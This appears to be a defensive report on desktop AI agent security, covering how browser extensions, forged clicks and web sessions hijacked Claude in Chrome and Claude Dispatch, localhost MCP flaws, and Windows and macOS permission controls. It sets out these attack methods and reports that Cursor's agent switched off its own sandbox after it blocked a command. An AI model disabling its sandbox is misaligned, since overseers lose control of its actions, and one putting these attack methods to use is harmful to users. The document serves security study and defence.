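The cloud design also sends more of Ana's data to Anthropic. Even a local session sends the text Claude reads to the model on Anthropic's servers, but a local script could add up 400 invoices and show the model only the total, so the invoices would stay on the computer. In a cloud session, the script runs on Anthropic's servers, so the app has to send copies of all 400 invoices there. An accountant who has promised clients that their documents won't leave the office couldn't use a cloud session for this job.

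The sandbox can't run local MCP servers either. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, a session can use servers on the user's computer only while the desktop app is open and connected. Suppose Ana schedules a nightly task that needs her local accounting database. If she shuts her laptop, the task still starts but can't reach the database.

When the app is open, the local server runs as it did in the second design, with all the access that Ana's account has. The move to the cloud therefore further isolated her computer from the code that Claude writes, but it did not confine the invoice reader. If an administrator turns local servers off, a cloud session can still use the desktop app's file tools, which are limited to the connected folders.

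Anthropic directs people who want new tasks to run on their own computers to Claude Code in the desktop app, but they lose Cowork's VM by switching. Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work natively on Windows, so a Windows user who leaves Cowork to keep files off Anthropic's servers could give Claude's commands more access to the computer than Cowork's local VM did.

Organizations can also use Claude Desktop on third-party, which keeps Cowork's local VM and sends conversations to a model provider the organization chooses. According to Anthropic, if that provider is Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the provider handles the conversations and Anthropic doesn't receive them. With Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic still operates the models. In all three cases, files that the model doesn't need to read can stay on the employee's computer, and the organization configures the folders, network rules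 and extensions itself.

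## Browser and editor connections: who may give a desktop agent orders

When a cloud session requests one of Ana's invoices, the Claude Desktop app can check which folder the file is in, but not whether Ana wanted it opened. Other desktop agents have the same problem, because they take instructions from web pages, code editors and other devices. If an attacker can send instructions through one of these connections, the agent treats them as the user's own and carries them out with whatever access the user has granted, so the attacker doesn't need to escape a sandbox or hide text in an invoice.

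### What a browser extension can do

A browser extension is an add-on for a browser, such as an ad blocker or a password manager. Most don't involve AI, but Claude in Chrome (also called Claude for Chrome) is an extension that lets Claude read web pages, click and type. Chrome, Edge, Brave, Opera and several other browsers share a code base called Chromium and have much the same permission system. Developers list the permissions an extension needs in a manifest. Unlike an MCPB manifest, this list is enforced by the browser.

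| Permission | What the browser extension can do | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Named sites | Work with the listed websites, or with every site | A price tracker for three shops |
| Page access | Run its own script inside pages on those sites, where it can read text, fill in forms and click buttons | An ad blocker that removes banners |
| Browser functions | Use features such as tabs, downloads or rules that change network requests | A tool that sorts open tabs |
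| Native messaging | Exchange messages with a program outside the browser, if that program has approved it | A password manager with a desktop app |

A script with page access can read what the user sees after logging in, but the browser's sandbox keeps the script from freely reading the disk or starting programs.

Attackers have gotten such add-ons into the official stores. Zargarov's *When Productivity Extensions Become Attack Platforms* describes 32 malicious browser extensions in the Chrome and Edge stores, with more than 6,150 users in total. They posed as tools such as text counters and note-taking apps, and fetched their settings from the attackers' servers, so the attackers could change the extensions' behavior without another store review. The campaign mainly tracked browsing and earned fraudulent commissions, and did not target AI agents.

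The damage such a script can do depends on what the page controls. On a shop's website, it might read Ana's order history. Now suppose she uses a web page to direct an agent on her computer, and an attacker has taken over her ad blocker:

1. The ad blocker has permission to run a script in that page.
2. The script submits a request, as Ana could.
3. The website passes the request to the agent under Ana's login.
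4. The agent opens a file or runs a command that Ana's settings allow.

The ad blocker has stayed inside the browser's sandbox and used only the access Ana gave it. The agent is the confused deputy because it can do things on the computer that the ad blocker can't.

### Native messaging and the Claude Desktop dispute

Native messaging is the official route from a browser extension to a local program. The program registers by placing a small file in the browser's settings folder. For an invented invoice helper, it could look like this:

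```json
{
  "name": "com.example.invoice_helper",
  "description": "Invoice helper",
  "path": "/Applications/Invoices.app/Contents/MacOS/helper",
  "type": "stdio",
  "allowed_origins": [
    "chrome-extension://<extension ID>/"
  ]
}
```

When a browser extension calls the helper program, the browser checks the extension's ID against the list of allowed extensions. If the ID is listed, the browser starts the helper and passes messages between the two over standard input and output. The helper runs outside the browser's sandbox, with the user's own permissions.

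That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine* complains that Claude Desktop had registered such a helper on a Mac without asking. The post reports identical files for seven browsers, of which only Chrome and Brave were installed. Each file approved three extension IDs, although the blogger had never installed a Claude browser extension. Claude Desktop's logs recorded 31 rounds of installation, and the blogger concluded that the app would replace any file a user deleted. At the time, Anthropic's documentation listed only Chrome and Edge as supported.

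The logs and files are good evidence that Claude Desktop did this. They don't support the word "spyware", since the author concedes that the helper does nothing until an approved browser extension calls it, and reports no data collection. The post also puts the risk of prompt injection at about one in four, based on Anthropic's 23.6% success rate for attacks on Claude for Chrome without defences. With the defences Anthropic had then, the rate was 11.2%, or about one in nine. The author also didn't show that a browser extension could make the helper run arbitrary commands, and describes the helper's purpose as letting Claude operate the browser.

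The complaint about consent is stronger. Claude Desktop could have waited until the user installed Claude's browser extension, then used a single prompt to ask to register the helper in that one browser. eWeek's *Claude Desktop’s Silent Browser Link Sparks Privacy Concerns* reported that Anthropic had made no public comment, and that nobody had confirmed whether the same thing happened on Windows or Linux.

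The list of approved IDs is a useful check on which browser extension is calling, but it can't detect whether something else is controlling that extension. Researchers found they could control Claude in Chrome, for example.

### Telling the user from a script

Claude in Chrome accepts some instructions from Anthropic's website. Chrome lets a browser extension name the sites that may send it messages. Koi found that Anthropic's first list covered every address ending in `.claude.ai`, which was too broad. One of those addresses hosted another company's CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots), and a flaw in it let outsiders run a script there, so any website the user visited could send Claude instructions without the user clicking anything. Anthropic has since patched the flaw, according to VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*.

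An exact address still doesn't identify who wrote a message. In the flaw that LayerX named ClaudeBleed, another browser extension ran a script inside the genuine claude.ai page. LayerX traced the flaw to code that accepted any script in the page without checking its source. The researchers reportedly used it to share Google Drive files with outsiders, send email and copy code from private GitHub repositories, among other things (Shrivastava, *Claude's Chrome extension vulnerable to exploitation despite a fix*). LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April 2026, and Anthropic replied that it already knew about it.

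Anthropic responded in May by replacing free text from the page with nine fixed tasks. That greatly reduced what an attacker could request, but three of the tasks read the user's email, latest Google document and calendar. The Hacker News' *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026) explains how Manifold Security started these tasks with a forged click. Browsers mark each click as coming from a person or a script, and Claude in Chrome didn't check the mark. The Hacker News inspected the code and confirmed that the July version still had the flaw.

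Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode, where the user must approve the task before Claude reads anything, and 9.6 for users who had let Claude act without asking. The approval box therefore still reduced the severity after the first check had failed. Manifold proposed rejecting clicks made by scripts, which takes one line of code and seems clearly worth doing. But a hostile script can also change what the page displays. LayerX relabelled buttons so that risky actions looked safe to Claude, and the same trick could lead a person to make a genuine click.

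### BragJack: five products, one approach

In September 2026, Forever Security published BragJack, a set of attacks on AI assistants in five Chromium-based products. Each product has a privileged part inside the browser that takes orders from a trusted web page (The Hacker News, *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon*, 2026). The researchers' browser extension needed two common permissions, to change web pages and to change network traffic. With these, it could put its own code into the trusted page and give orders as if it were the vendor.

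| Product | Control the AI agent | Read local files | Take screenshots | Use the camera and microphone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Edge | Yes | No | No | No |
| Opera Neon | Yes | No | No | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | No | No | No |

The differences come largely from what each vendor let its trusted page do. A hijacked page in Comet could read local files, which one in Edge couldn't, because Perplexity had given Comet's agent much broader powers. Least privilege therefore applies to the trusted page as well as to the agent it commands.

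Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw in July. Ankura (2026) reports that the vendors have patched all five flaws, though The Hacker News notes that the findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude come only from Forever Security. Nobody has reported a real attack using any of the flaws.

Defences against prompt injection are poorly suited to stopping this kind of attack because the text arrives as the user's own request, as it did when Anthropic's employee ran the malicious prompt. FIDES, for example, would label a forged request as trusted.

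### Limits on sites

Browser agents also need limits on which websites they use, because a logged-in browser can reach the user's bank, email and work accounts. In December 2025, Google published a design for the agent in Chrome that gives each task two sets of sites. The agent may only read sites in the first set, but may also click and type on sites in the second. A separate component decides whether a new site is relevant to the task. Google keeps web content away from this component so that a hostile page can't influence it.

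Suppose Ana asks the agent to compare a supplier's price list with the invoices in her online accounting service and flag any overcharges. The agent needs to read the supplier's site, and to read and write in the accounting service. If the price list contains a hidden instruction to open her email, Chrome should refuse, because the email site is unrelated to the task and is in neither the set of sites the agent may read nor the set it may write to. The agent could still flag the wrong invoice, because the task requires write access to the accounting service.

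Google's design also includes a second model that compares each proposed action with the user's goal. This model receives a description of the action but not the web page. Chrome prompts the user before the agent takes certain steps, such as making a purchase, sending a message or signing in with a saved password.

These limits are well suited to hostile pages but would do less against a forged request, because the attacker would choose the task. If the forged request is to summarize Ana's latest email, her email site is relevant and reading it matches the stated goal. The prompt before sending a message could still stop the agent from emailing the summary.

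According to longform.social, administrators of Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can allow or block particular sites for Claude in Chrome. A fixed list like this applies whatever the task, so a company could use it to block its payroll site, but it would probably have to allow email.

### Claude Dispatch: a web session accepted as the user

The attacks so far mostly stayed inside the browser. Claude Dispatch, a Cowork feature for sending tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, extended the problem to the whole computer. On 4 November 2026, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* reported that a browser extension able to control claude.ai could use Dispatch to run code on the user's computer.

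The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reports that Dispatch accepted an ordinary claude.ai web session, even though claude.ai showed no link to the feature. This was a mistake because a session doesn't prove that the user made a particular request. When Ana logs in to claude.ai, her browser receives a session token and attaches it to later requests. A script in the page can use the same session, so the token shows only that someone logged in to her account in that browser.

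The session gave access to an agent that could work with local files, install software and run commands. Claude asked for approval, but the questions appeared in the web page that the attacker's script controlled, so the script could answer them. Weizman's harmless test opened the Calculator without exploiting any flaw in the browser.

The attack works only if the user is signed in to both claude.ai and Claude Desktop, has Dispatch turned on, and has a browser extension that can run scripts on claude.ai. The computer must also be awake with the desktop app open. The extension could be malicious from the start, or an attacker could take over a legitimate one through an update or a security flaw.

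Weizman tested the attack on only one computer but argues that it would also work between two. If Ana uses her personal Claude account on her work laptop, a hostile browser extension on her home computer could send commands to the laptop. Her employer might control every browser extension on the laptop and still miss the one at home. Forever Security, which sells endpoint protection, says it has seen personal accounts on its customers' work computers with Dispatch turned on across devices, but it gives no numbers.

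Anthropic's response is known mainly from the researchers:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 May | Forever Security reports the flaw |
| 19 May | Anthropic accepts it as valid but closes the report as a duplicate of an issue it had found itself |
| 13 October | Anthropic tells the researchers it will retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of the month |
| Late October | Anthropic updates its help page, which closes Dispatch to new users and lets some existing ones continue "for now", with no mention of retirement |
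| Early November | The researchers say the attack still works |

Lyons writes in *Anthropic won't fix a Claude Dispatch flaw* that the company has done nothing to close the hole since May. Retiring Dispatch would close it, but existing users stayed exposed for nearly six months after the report. If claude.ai offered no way to open Dispatch, Anthropic could probably have refused ordinary web sessions in the meantime with little disruption to users.

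Weizman also claims that Claude Code Remote Control and Cowork sessions allow the same attack because they too let a web page direct an agent. The write-up contains no test of either, and Anthropic appears not to have answered the claim publicly. The shared design makes it plausible that a script could send requests, but it is less clear what those requests could achieve. In a cloud Cowork session, for example, an attacker could use a forged request to steal invoices from Ana's connected folders, but would need a suitable local MCP server to start a program on her laptop. Forever Security has promised a follow-up.

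### A local connection with no authentication

Claude Code's editor extension had a related flaw in 2025 that attackers could exploit without a browser extension. To connect Claude Code in the terminal to an editor such as VS Code, the editor extension ran a small MCP server at localhost, the address a computer uses to contact itself. Developers often treat such a server as private because other machines can't normally connect to it.

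A web page, however, runs in a browser on the same computer, and browsers let pages open WebSockets (two-way connections) to localhost. The rule that normally keeps websites from reading each other's data doesn't block these connections. Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) explains that a website could find the server by trying one port number after another. The server required no proof of identity, so the website could then call its tools, including ones that read files and ran code in notebooks open in the editor.

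Anthropic published an advisory in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in version 1.0.24. The editor extension now stores a secret token in a local file, and Claude Code has to present the token when it connects. An ordinary web page can't read the file, and guessing is no longer practical. A computer has at most 65,536 port numbers, while a random token of 128 bits, a common length, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

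The token wouldn't stop a malicious program already running under the user's account, because that program could also read the file. It does distinguish Claude Code from a website, which was enough to fix this flaw. A credential also fails to identify the sender if hostile code can use it without reading it. Dispatch required a credential, but the browser attached it to any request from the page, including those made by the attacker's script.

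Datadog Security Labs lists similar mistakes in other MCP software from the same year. MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing servers, had a flaw rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity that a web page could exploit to run code. Some servers listened on every network interface instead of only localhost, so other devices on the same network could reach them.

### Trusting a project folder

An editor or coding agent can also take commands from the files it opens. A software project often contains settings that start tests, set up tools or launch MCP servers, so a project downloaded from a stranger can include commands the stranger chose. Editors therefore ask whether the user trusts a folder before acting on its settings.

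Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project to review a proposed change, and the project's settings file defined a hook. Claude Code read the file during startup and ran the hook before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed each flaw by leaving the project's settings unread until the user had answered. It advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and connecting to localhost as they would a request from the internet.

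VS Code's version of this prompt is called Workspace Trust. Until the user trusts a folder, VS Code opens it in a restricted mode that disables automatic tasks, debugging, and some settings and add-ons. Cursor is based on VS Code and has the same feature, but in 2025 Cursor shipped with it off by default, so a task set to start when a folder opened could run without a prompt.

Users approve MCP servers separately. VS Code prompts the user to trust a server before starting it for the first time, and again if its configuration changes. Cursor also prompted users to approve new servers, but it tied the approval to the server's name, so someone who could edit a shared project could wait for a colleague to approve a harmless server, then replace its command. Cursor 1.3, released in July 2025, fixed this flaw (CVE-2025-54136) by prompting again after any change.

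People disagree about how much a user accepts by trusting a folder. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes Forever Security's tests of the small browsers that coding assistants use to preview pages. In VS Code, Codex and Claude Desktop, an HTML file in a project could read the rest of the disk after the user clicked a link the assistant offered. VS Code and Claude Desktop checked that such pages read only from the project folder, but the check didn't cover background scripts that the pages could start. Codex had no folder check.

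Microsoft and Anthropic declined Forever's reports because the user had already trusted the project. Anthropic did accept a report that another company, Noma Security, filed a day later. OpenAI had not replied to Forever's July report. VS Code and Codex still had no fix on 29 October. Weizman told Help Net Security that assistants are unusable in an untrusted project, so everyone accepts the trust prompt and it gives "zero protection".

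The vendors have a point, because a developer who runs a trusted project's code usually gives it access to the same files. But a developer who only previews a report hasn't chosen to run the project's programs. VS Code and Claude Desktop also had a folder check that was evidently meant to limit the page, and a check that fails is a bug whether or not the user trusts the folder. "Zero protection" is an overstatement, since the prompt helps someone who declines it, but the high approval rates for Claude Code's prompts suggest few people would decline.

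The harm goes beyond the stolen files, because a page that can read the whole disk can also read access tokens stored in ordinary files. Claude Code's editor extension uses a token to block websites, and it stores that token in an ordinary file.

Cursor's built-in browser had a different flaw. A web page could pass a hidden command to the agent, and the user could approve it with one keypress. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command in Forever's test, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing in the page had told it to. If an agent can turn off its own sandbox, the user's approval is the only firm limit. The attack depended on the model and didn't always work, and Cursor patched the flaw on 1 October.

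### Four checks before a desktop agent acts

These cases suggest four checks for an agent that accepts requests from outside its own interface. It should establish who sent the request, whether the user intended it, and which device it may affect. Before a dangerous step, it should also ask the user again, through a prompt the sender can't control. Ordinary program code has to make these checks, because a forged request reaches the model as plausible text that appears to come from the user.

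| Attack | Sender's identity | User's intent | Target device | Confirmation outside the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A website reaches Claude in Chrome through a trusted subdomain | An exact address list stops it | Requiring a real click stops it | No effect | The user can refuse |
| Another browser extension forges a click on claude.ai | No effect, since the page is genuine | Requiring a real click stops it | No effect | The user can refuse |
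| A script on claude.ai uses Dispatch on the same computer | Accepting only a paired phone stops it | Needs proof from outside the page | No effect | The user can refuse |
| A script at home uses Dispatch to reach a work laptop | Accepting only a paired phone stops it | Needs proof from outside the page | Stopped if the laptop refuses remote tasks | The user can refuse |
| A website connects to Claude Code's editor extension | A secret token stops it | No click to check | No effect | The user can refuse |

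A desktop agent should identify the sender of an order as specifically as the connection allows, such as by one web address, one browser extension or one paired phone. In IT Brew's *What is workflow identity hijacking?*, Sasi Levi of Noma Security describes office AI workflows that use an employee's access to answer outsiders' requests. These workflows never check whether the sender is entitled to an answer, so the request doesn't need to contain a trick. Levi similarly recommends checking the sender first, then requiring separate authorization before any sensitive action.

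The user's intent is harder to establish. Claude in Chrome can check whether a click is real because its own code receives the click, but a remote server receives only a request, which a script can send without a click. The server would need evidence that the page can't produce, such as a fingerprint check on the user's phone. Limiting requests to a fixed set of tasks also helps, because it restricts what a forged request can contain.

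When one account covers several computers, being signed in on a laptop shouldn't be enough to make it accept commands from elsewhere. Ana should have to turn on remote tasks at the laptop and name the devices that may send them, and she should be able to remove a device later. Her employer should be able to switch the feature off. An attacker couldn't then use a personal Claude account at home to reach the office.

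**Renewed confirmation** has to appear outside the page that sent the request. If Claude Desktop showed its own window on Ana's laptop, a script in her browser couldn't click the confirm button. The window should name the device that sent the request and show the exact command, so Ana could notice a request from a browser she wasn't using. It should appear rarely, to limit approval fatigue.

A confirmation window on the laptop is inconvenient for a feature like Dispatch, whose users are often away from their computers. If Ana sends a task from a train, the phone app could ask for confirmation instead, which still keeps the decision out of her browser. That gives no protection if an attacker controls the phone, so for a step such as installing software, it would be safer to make the task wait until she is back at the laptop.

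## Windows and macOS: permissions enforced by the operating system

A confirmation window protects only the steps that a developer thought to put behind it. The operating system handles all requests to open files, so it can refuse any of them regardless of what the assistant or extension does. But to set different limits for different extensions, it has to tell them apart. Windows is starting to do this with separate accounts and containers, while macOS usually attributes an extension's access to the program that launched it.

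### How Windows registers a server

Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) announced a public preview of the on-device registry (ODR), a list of the MCP servers that assistants on a computer can use. Windows registers its own servers there, including ones for File Explorer and system settings. Other developers can add theirs, and how they add a server determines whether Windows can isolate it.

| How the server reaches the computer | How Windows treats it |
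|---|---|
| In an MSIX package, the Windows format for signed apps, or linked to one | Registers it automatically under the package's identity and runs it in a separate session |
| As an MCP bundle that an installer adds directly | Keeps it out of the registry unless the user reduces protections, and can't isolate it |
| By hand, with the command-line tool `odr.exe` | Can list remote servers and local ones, but can't isolate a local server that has no package |
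| In the host's own configuration file | Treats it as any other program the user runs |

The one-click bundle format therefore does not qualify for isolation. Neither do most existing servers, which are JavaScript or Python scripts, because Microsoft requires an isolated server to be an `.exe` program with a package identity. Their developers would have to build each script into a program and package it. The package's manifest must also contain a fixed list of the server's tools, which an administrator can read without starting the server.

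Microsoft has published little about what happens when an assistant calls a registered server. The security company Origin worked it out by reverse engineering a preview version. According to Origin's *ODR* (2026), a call from Ana's assistant to her invoice reader would go roughly like this:

1. The assistant looks up the server in the registry and finds a command that starts `odr.exe`. Windows substituted this command for the server's own when Ana installed the package.
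2. `odr.exe` works out which program is calling. It examines the chain of processes that led to the call, and collects the caller's certificate, product name and package details.
3. It checks where the server may run and whether this user may have access to it.
4. It starts the server under a different account and passes messages between the two.

Windows saves users' consent decisions in a database and logs the exchanges between assistants and servers. Origin also found a built-in list of programs that `odr.exe` rejects as callers, including Command Prompt and PowerShell. Presumably Microsoft excluded them because almost any program can start another through a command shell, so approving the shell would in effect approve almost any program.

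None of this applies to an assistant that ignores the registry. Origin confirmed that developers don't have to register their servers, so a host can still start a server directly, with all of Ana's ambient authority.

### A second account for the agent

The isolation comes from a feature called the agent workspace. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced it for Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that operates applications on the user's behalf. The agent gets its own standard account and a separate Windows session with its own desktop, so it can work while Ana uses hers. Windows already keeps users out of each other's files, so the ordinary account rules enforce much of the isolation. Microsoft considers this lighter than a full virtual machine for common tasks.

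Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a Windows feature that is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so turns it on for everyone who uses the computer. In the first preview, turning it on also gave agents read and write access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Since a build released in December 2025, Windows asks the user before granting this access. The user can choose "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent, but the choice covers all six folders together.

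An isolated MCP server starts without access to any known folders. Its package can declare that it needs a particular one, and Windows then prompts the user. But Microsoft gives the permission to the host, so every server that the host uses receives it. Windows can identify which package each server came from, but it does not use this information when it grants access to the files.

The invoice reader and the website checker therefore can't have the separate limits they had under AgentBound. In the Windows preview, both servers can use the internet, and once Ana approves file access for the invoice reader, the website checker has it too.

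Ana's invoices pose another difficulty. They are in `C:\Users\Ana\Invoices`, which is not one of the six folders, so the prompt doesn't cover them. She could share that folder with the agent's account separately, or move it into Documents. If she moves it and approves the request, the result is as follows:

| Attempted action | Result |
|---|---|
| The invoice reader opens an invoice | Allowed |
| The invoice reader opens Ana's tax records, also in Documents | Allowed |
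| The invoice reader opens a login key elsewhere in her profile | Refused |
| The website checker opens an invoice | Allowed, because the same host uses it |
| Either server sends a document to an attacker's site | Allowed |
| Either server controls a program on Ana's own desktop | Refused |
| The invoice reader writes a false bank account number in the spreadsheet | Allowed |

This protects Ana's passwords and keys much better than ambient authority does, but it protects her documents hardly any better. Access to six folders with no expiry date does not meet Microsoft's own principles, which call for privileges that are "granular, specific and time bound".

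### What the log can prove

Microsoft also has a design principle that every action by an agent should be distinguishable from the user's actions, and that Windows should be able to verify the agent's actions with a tamper-evident log. The log documented for the preview is narrower. Users and administrators can record the interactions between MCP clients and servers, which would show that Ana's assistant asked for the March invoice.

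If the invoice reader opened Ana's tax records without being asked, no MCP message would show it. Windows can record file access by account when an administrator turns on auditing. Because the agent has a separate account, the entry for the tax file would show that account instead of Ana's. An investigator would know that an agent had opened the file but, with two servers running under the same agent account, might not know which server did.

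### Microsoft Execution Containers

In 2026 Microsoft shifted its emphasis to a different product, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which it introduced in *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026). Developers use this kit to put an agent, or part of one, into a container and list the files and network destinations it may use. The agent can't change this policy to widen its own access. MXC became generally available on 7 October, according to Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*.

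MXC is mostly a common interface to other isolation tools. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* reports that MXC's process containers use AppContainer on Windows, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Session containers, which exist only on Windows, add a separate account, desktop and clipboard. MXC also supports Linux containers and small virtual machines for riskier work.

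A process container would let the developer of Ana's assistant write nearly the policy the invoice job needs: read one folder, write to another, and contact only the supplier's site. The folder doesn't have to be one of the six. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* shows one partner, Replit, working on a folder the user selects, and another, Simular, blocking shell commands from writing outside an allowed workspace.

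It is hard to know in advance what a program needs. OpenAI had rejected AppContainer for Codex for this reason, yet Codex now supports MXC, according to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*. Clubic describes two modes that help. "Learning" enforces the policy and writes each refusal to a report. "Permissive" lets forbidden operations through and records them. A developer might learn from such a report that the invoice reader fails because it saves a temporary file beside the spreadsheet. Developers need to read these reports carefully, because adding every refused path to the policy would also add any that an attacker tried.

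By autumn 2026 the various Windows controls had reached different stages:

| Control | Status | How a server escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Registry with isolated servers | Public preview since November 2025, with documentation still marked prerelease in June 2026 | The host starts the server directly, or the user reduces protections |
| Agent workspace | Experimental, for Windows Insiders, off by default | The agent runs in the user's session |
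| MXC process containers | Generally available | The developer doesn't adopt MXC, or leaves the server outside the container |
| MXC session containers | Experimental in June, included in the October release | The same |
| MXC micro-VMs | Experimental | The same |
| Company policies for MXC through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service | Announced for "soon" | Not applicable yet |
| Attribution of agent activity through Entra, Microsoft's identity service | Announced for "soon" | Not applicable yet |

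The June entry for session containers comes from Origin, which listed them among the experimental options in its tests. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) likewise describes the Intune policies as still to come. Microsoft's current developer page is organized around MXC and doesn't mention the registry or the agent workspace. This may mean Microsoft now sees MXC as the main approach, though it has not withdrawn the older previews.

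MXC is the stronger of the two designs but has the larger gap in coverage. Microsoft says developers can use it to contain generated code, plug-ins, tools or the whole agent. GitHub Copilot CLI, the first example, uses it for code that the agent generates and runs. This use doesn't by itself confine a third-party MCP server, the same gap as in Claude Code's and Codex's command sandboxes. If a developer puts the agent and all its servers into one container, they share one set of permissions.

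### Whose permission a Mac server uses

macOS has asked users about folders since 2019, when Apple extended its privacy prompts to the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders and to external and network drives. The part of macOS that handles these prompts is called Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC). It records each answer by program and by kind of access, along with details of the program's code signature, so another program can't obtain the grant by copying its name.

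TCC does not cover the whole home folder. Ana's invoices are in `/Users/ana/Invoices` and her login keys are in `/Users/ana/.ssh`, and an unsandboxed program can open both without a prompt. Ana's choice of folder kept the invoices out of a Windows agent's reach, but it leaves them unprotected on a Mac. TCC also has no permission that controls internet access.

For the folders it does cover, TCC must determine which program is requesting access. Many applications consist of several processes, and users wouldn't recognize the name of an obscure helper in a prompt. macOS therefore looks for the responsible process, normally the application that started the others. For example, if Ana has given Terminal access to her Documents folder, the commands she runs there can access the folder too.

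An MCP server fits the same pattern. Suppose a host starts Ana's invoice reader with `node server/invoices.js`, and the server tries to open a file in Documents:

1. macOS traces the `node` process back to the host.
2. If the host has no grant, Ana sees a prompt with the host's name on it.
3. If she agrees, TCC records the grant for the host.
4. The next server that the host starts can open files in Documents without a prompt.

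A coding agent that Ana runs in Terminal would use the permissions granted to Terminal, and so would the agent's servers. This is most dangerous if she has given Terminal Full Disk Access, which gives access to nearly everything, including her mail. Approvals for controlling other applications work similarly. Each one covers the program in control and the program it controls, so if Ana lets her assistant operate Apple Notes for one extension, another extension may be able to operate it too.

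A host can start a server without being responsible for its permissions. In *The Curious Case of the Responsible Process*, engineers at the Qt company, which makes tools for building applications, describe an undocumented macOS call that starts a child process responsible for its own permissions. Apple's debugger LLDB uses the call so that the program under test doesn't use the debugger's permissions. If a host used it to start a server, the prompt would name the server's program instead of the host.

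For most servers that program is `node` or `python`. TCC identifies the executable file and its signature, not the script it is running. Two extensions that use the same copy of Node.js would therefore share whatever permissions Ana granted to either. To get separate permissions, each extension would need its own signed program and a host that declined responsibility for it. Script-based servers don't normally meet these conditions.

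In February 2026, Apple announced that Xcode 26.3, its programming tool, would let coding agents use Xcode's functions through MCP. This gives agents more tools to call but does not resolve whose permission grants a local server uses.

### Access by selection

Under Apple's App Sandbox, an application can initially access little beyond its own storage folder. Its developer must declare any further access, such as outgoing connections, in the application's signed entitlements. When a user clicks "Open", a system process shows the file dialog without exposing the listed files to the application. macOS then extends the application's sandbox to the file the user picks, or to the chosen folder and its contents.

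Choosing a file or folder also grants permission to use it, much as with Hardy's capabilities. The folder picker for Claude's desktop extensions looks much the same to Ana, but the operating system doesn't enforce her choice.

Access to a folder the user has selected normally ends when the application quits. An application that needs the folder again can save a security-scoped bookmark, a token that restores access later.

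Apple requires applications in its Mac App Store to use the App Sandbox, but not applications that people download elsewhere. A program started by a sandboxed application inherits the sandbox, which should suit MCP servers. But according to Apple's documentation, the child inherits only the fixed rights in the application's entitlements, not access to files that the user selected after launch. A sandboxed host would have to pass that access on deliberately, or read each invoice itself and send the server the contents. Claude Desktop evidently doesn't confine its local servers with an inherited sandbox.

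*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended the idea beyond files with "access control gadgets", buttons that the operating system controls inside an application's window. When the user presses a camera gadget, the application can use the camera without a separate prompt. The system checks that a person pressed the button and that the application hadn't hidden or disguised it. Grants could last for a single use or a session, and some could be scheduled or permanent.

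The researchers surveyed a few hundred people and found that most expected an application to use a camera or a location when they asked it to, which is how the design works. They also reviewed published browser security flaws and judged that the design would have prevented about four-fifths of the relevant ones in Chrome and nearly all in Firefox. The review did not test the design against attackers. The survey respondents were thinking of applications that wait for a click, whereas an agent chooses its own next step.

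An agent that can operate the mouse adds a further problem, because it might press the button in a permission dialog itself. Microsoft's session isolation prevents this by running the agent in a separate session, isolated from the user's desktop and input devices, so it can't click on a dialog in Ana's session.

### Files the user can't name

Selecting files in a dialog works when Ana knows which ones she wants to share. But she might ask her assistant to find every invoice from one supplier over the past three years. There are 36 of them among 20,000 files, some in Downloads under names like `scan0043.pdf`. She can't select them in a dialog because she needs the assistant to find them first.

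She could select her whole home folder. The assistant could then complete the task, but she would give up nearly all the protection, because it would have access to 20,000 files when it needs only 36.

A trusted search component would be better. It would hold the broad access, have no network connection, and accept only a search request from the assistant. It would show Ana the candidate files in a system window, say 45 of them, and she could remove nine. The assistant would receive access to the other 36 only after she confirms. Until then, it should not receive even the file names, since a name such as `divorce-settlement.pdf` can reveal private information.

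The component needs to search well. A keyword search would miss scanned invoices, so it might need a model that reads images, and a hostile document could then mislead that model. The only damage would be a wrong entry in the list. Ana would have a fair chance of noticing it among 45 files, but a poor chance among 2,000, where she would probably press "Select all".

The File Explorer server in Windows already provides part of this arrangement, because it is a system component that agents use to retrieve files. But the consent Microsoft documents covers folders, so the assistant can get the results without Ana first choosing among them. On a Mac, a sandboxed assistant could approximate the design by asking a separate search program to find the files and then presenting them for selection, though the assistant's developer would have to build most of it.

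Selection also fails for jobs that run while Ana is away. To process new invoices every night, the assistant needs a standing grant. If she puts incoming invoices in a dedicated folder, that grant can be limited to the folder.

### The two systems compared

| | Windows registry and workspace | MXC on Windows | macOS privacy permissions | macOS App Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Knows each server's package, but grants files to the host | Whatever the developer puts in the container | The responsible program, usually the host | The signed application |
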